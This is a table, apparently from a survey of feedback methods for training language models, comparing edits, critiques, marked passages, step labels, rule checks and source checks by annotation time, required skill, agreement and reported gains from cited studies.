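| Edit | Yang and colleagues: 11 min | Finding and repairing faults | Chakrabarty and colleagues: moderate on which passages need work | What changed, but not why | Misra and colleagues: later answers needed less editing, with simulated users |
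| Correcting and continuing | Yang and colleagues: 5.5 min | Finding the first fault and the right word | | Where the answer went wrong and what replaced it | |
| Critique | | Finding and explaining a fault | | The stated reason | Chen and colleagues: correct programs rose from 26% to 36% |
| Marked passages | Wu and colleagues: 6 min for one answer. CH-Wang and colleagues: 8 min for two | Finding faults | Wu and colleagues: higher than for preferences. CH-Wang and colleagues: negligible | Where the fault is and what type | CH-Wang and colleagues: Elo of 1634, against 1465 for preference pairs |
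| Step label | | Following the reasoning | | The first wrong step | Lightman and colleagues: better choice among finished solutions |
| Rule check | | Applying a written rule | Tamber and colleagues: 78% on whether a message leaked private information | A verdict on each rule | Mu and colleagues: safety score of 97.1, against 91.7 for human ratings, with a model applying the rules |
| Source check | Nakano and colleagues: 10 min for two answers | Judging evidence | Nakano and colleagues: 73% on the better answer | Which claims the sources support | |
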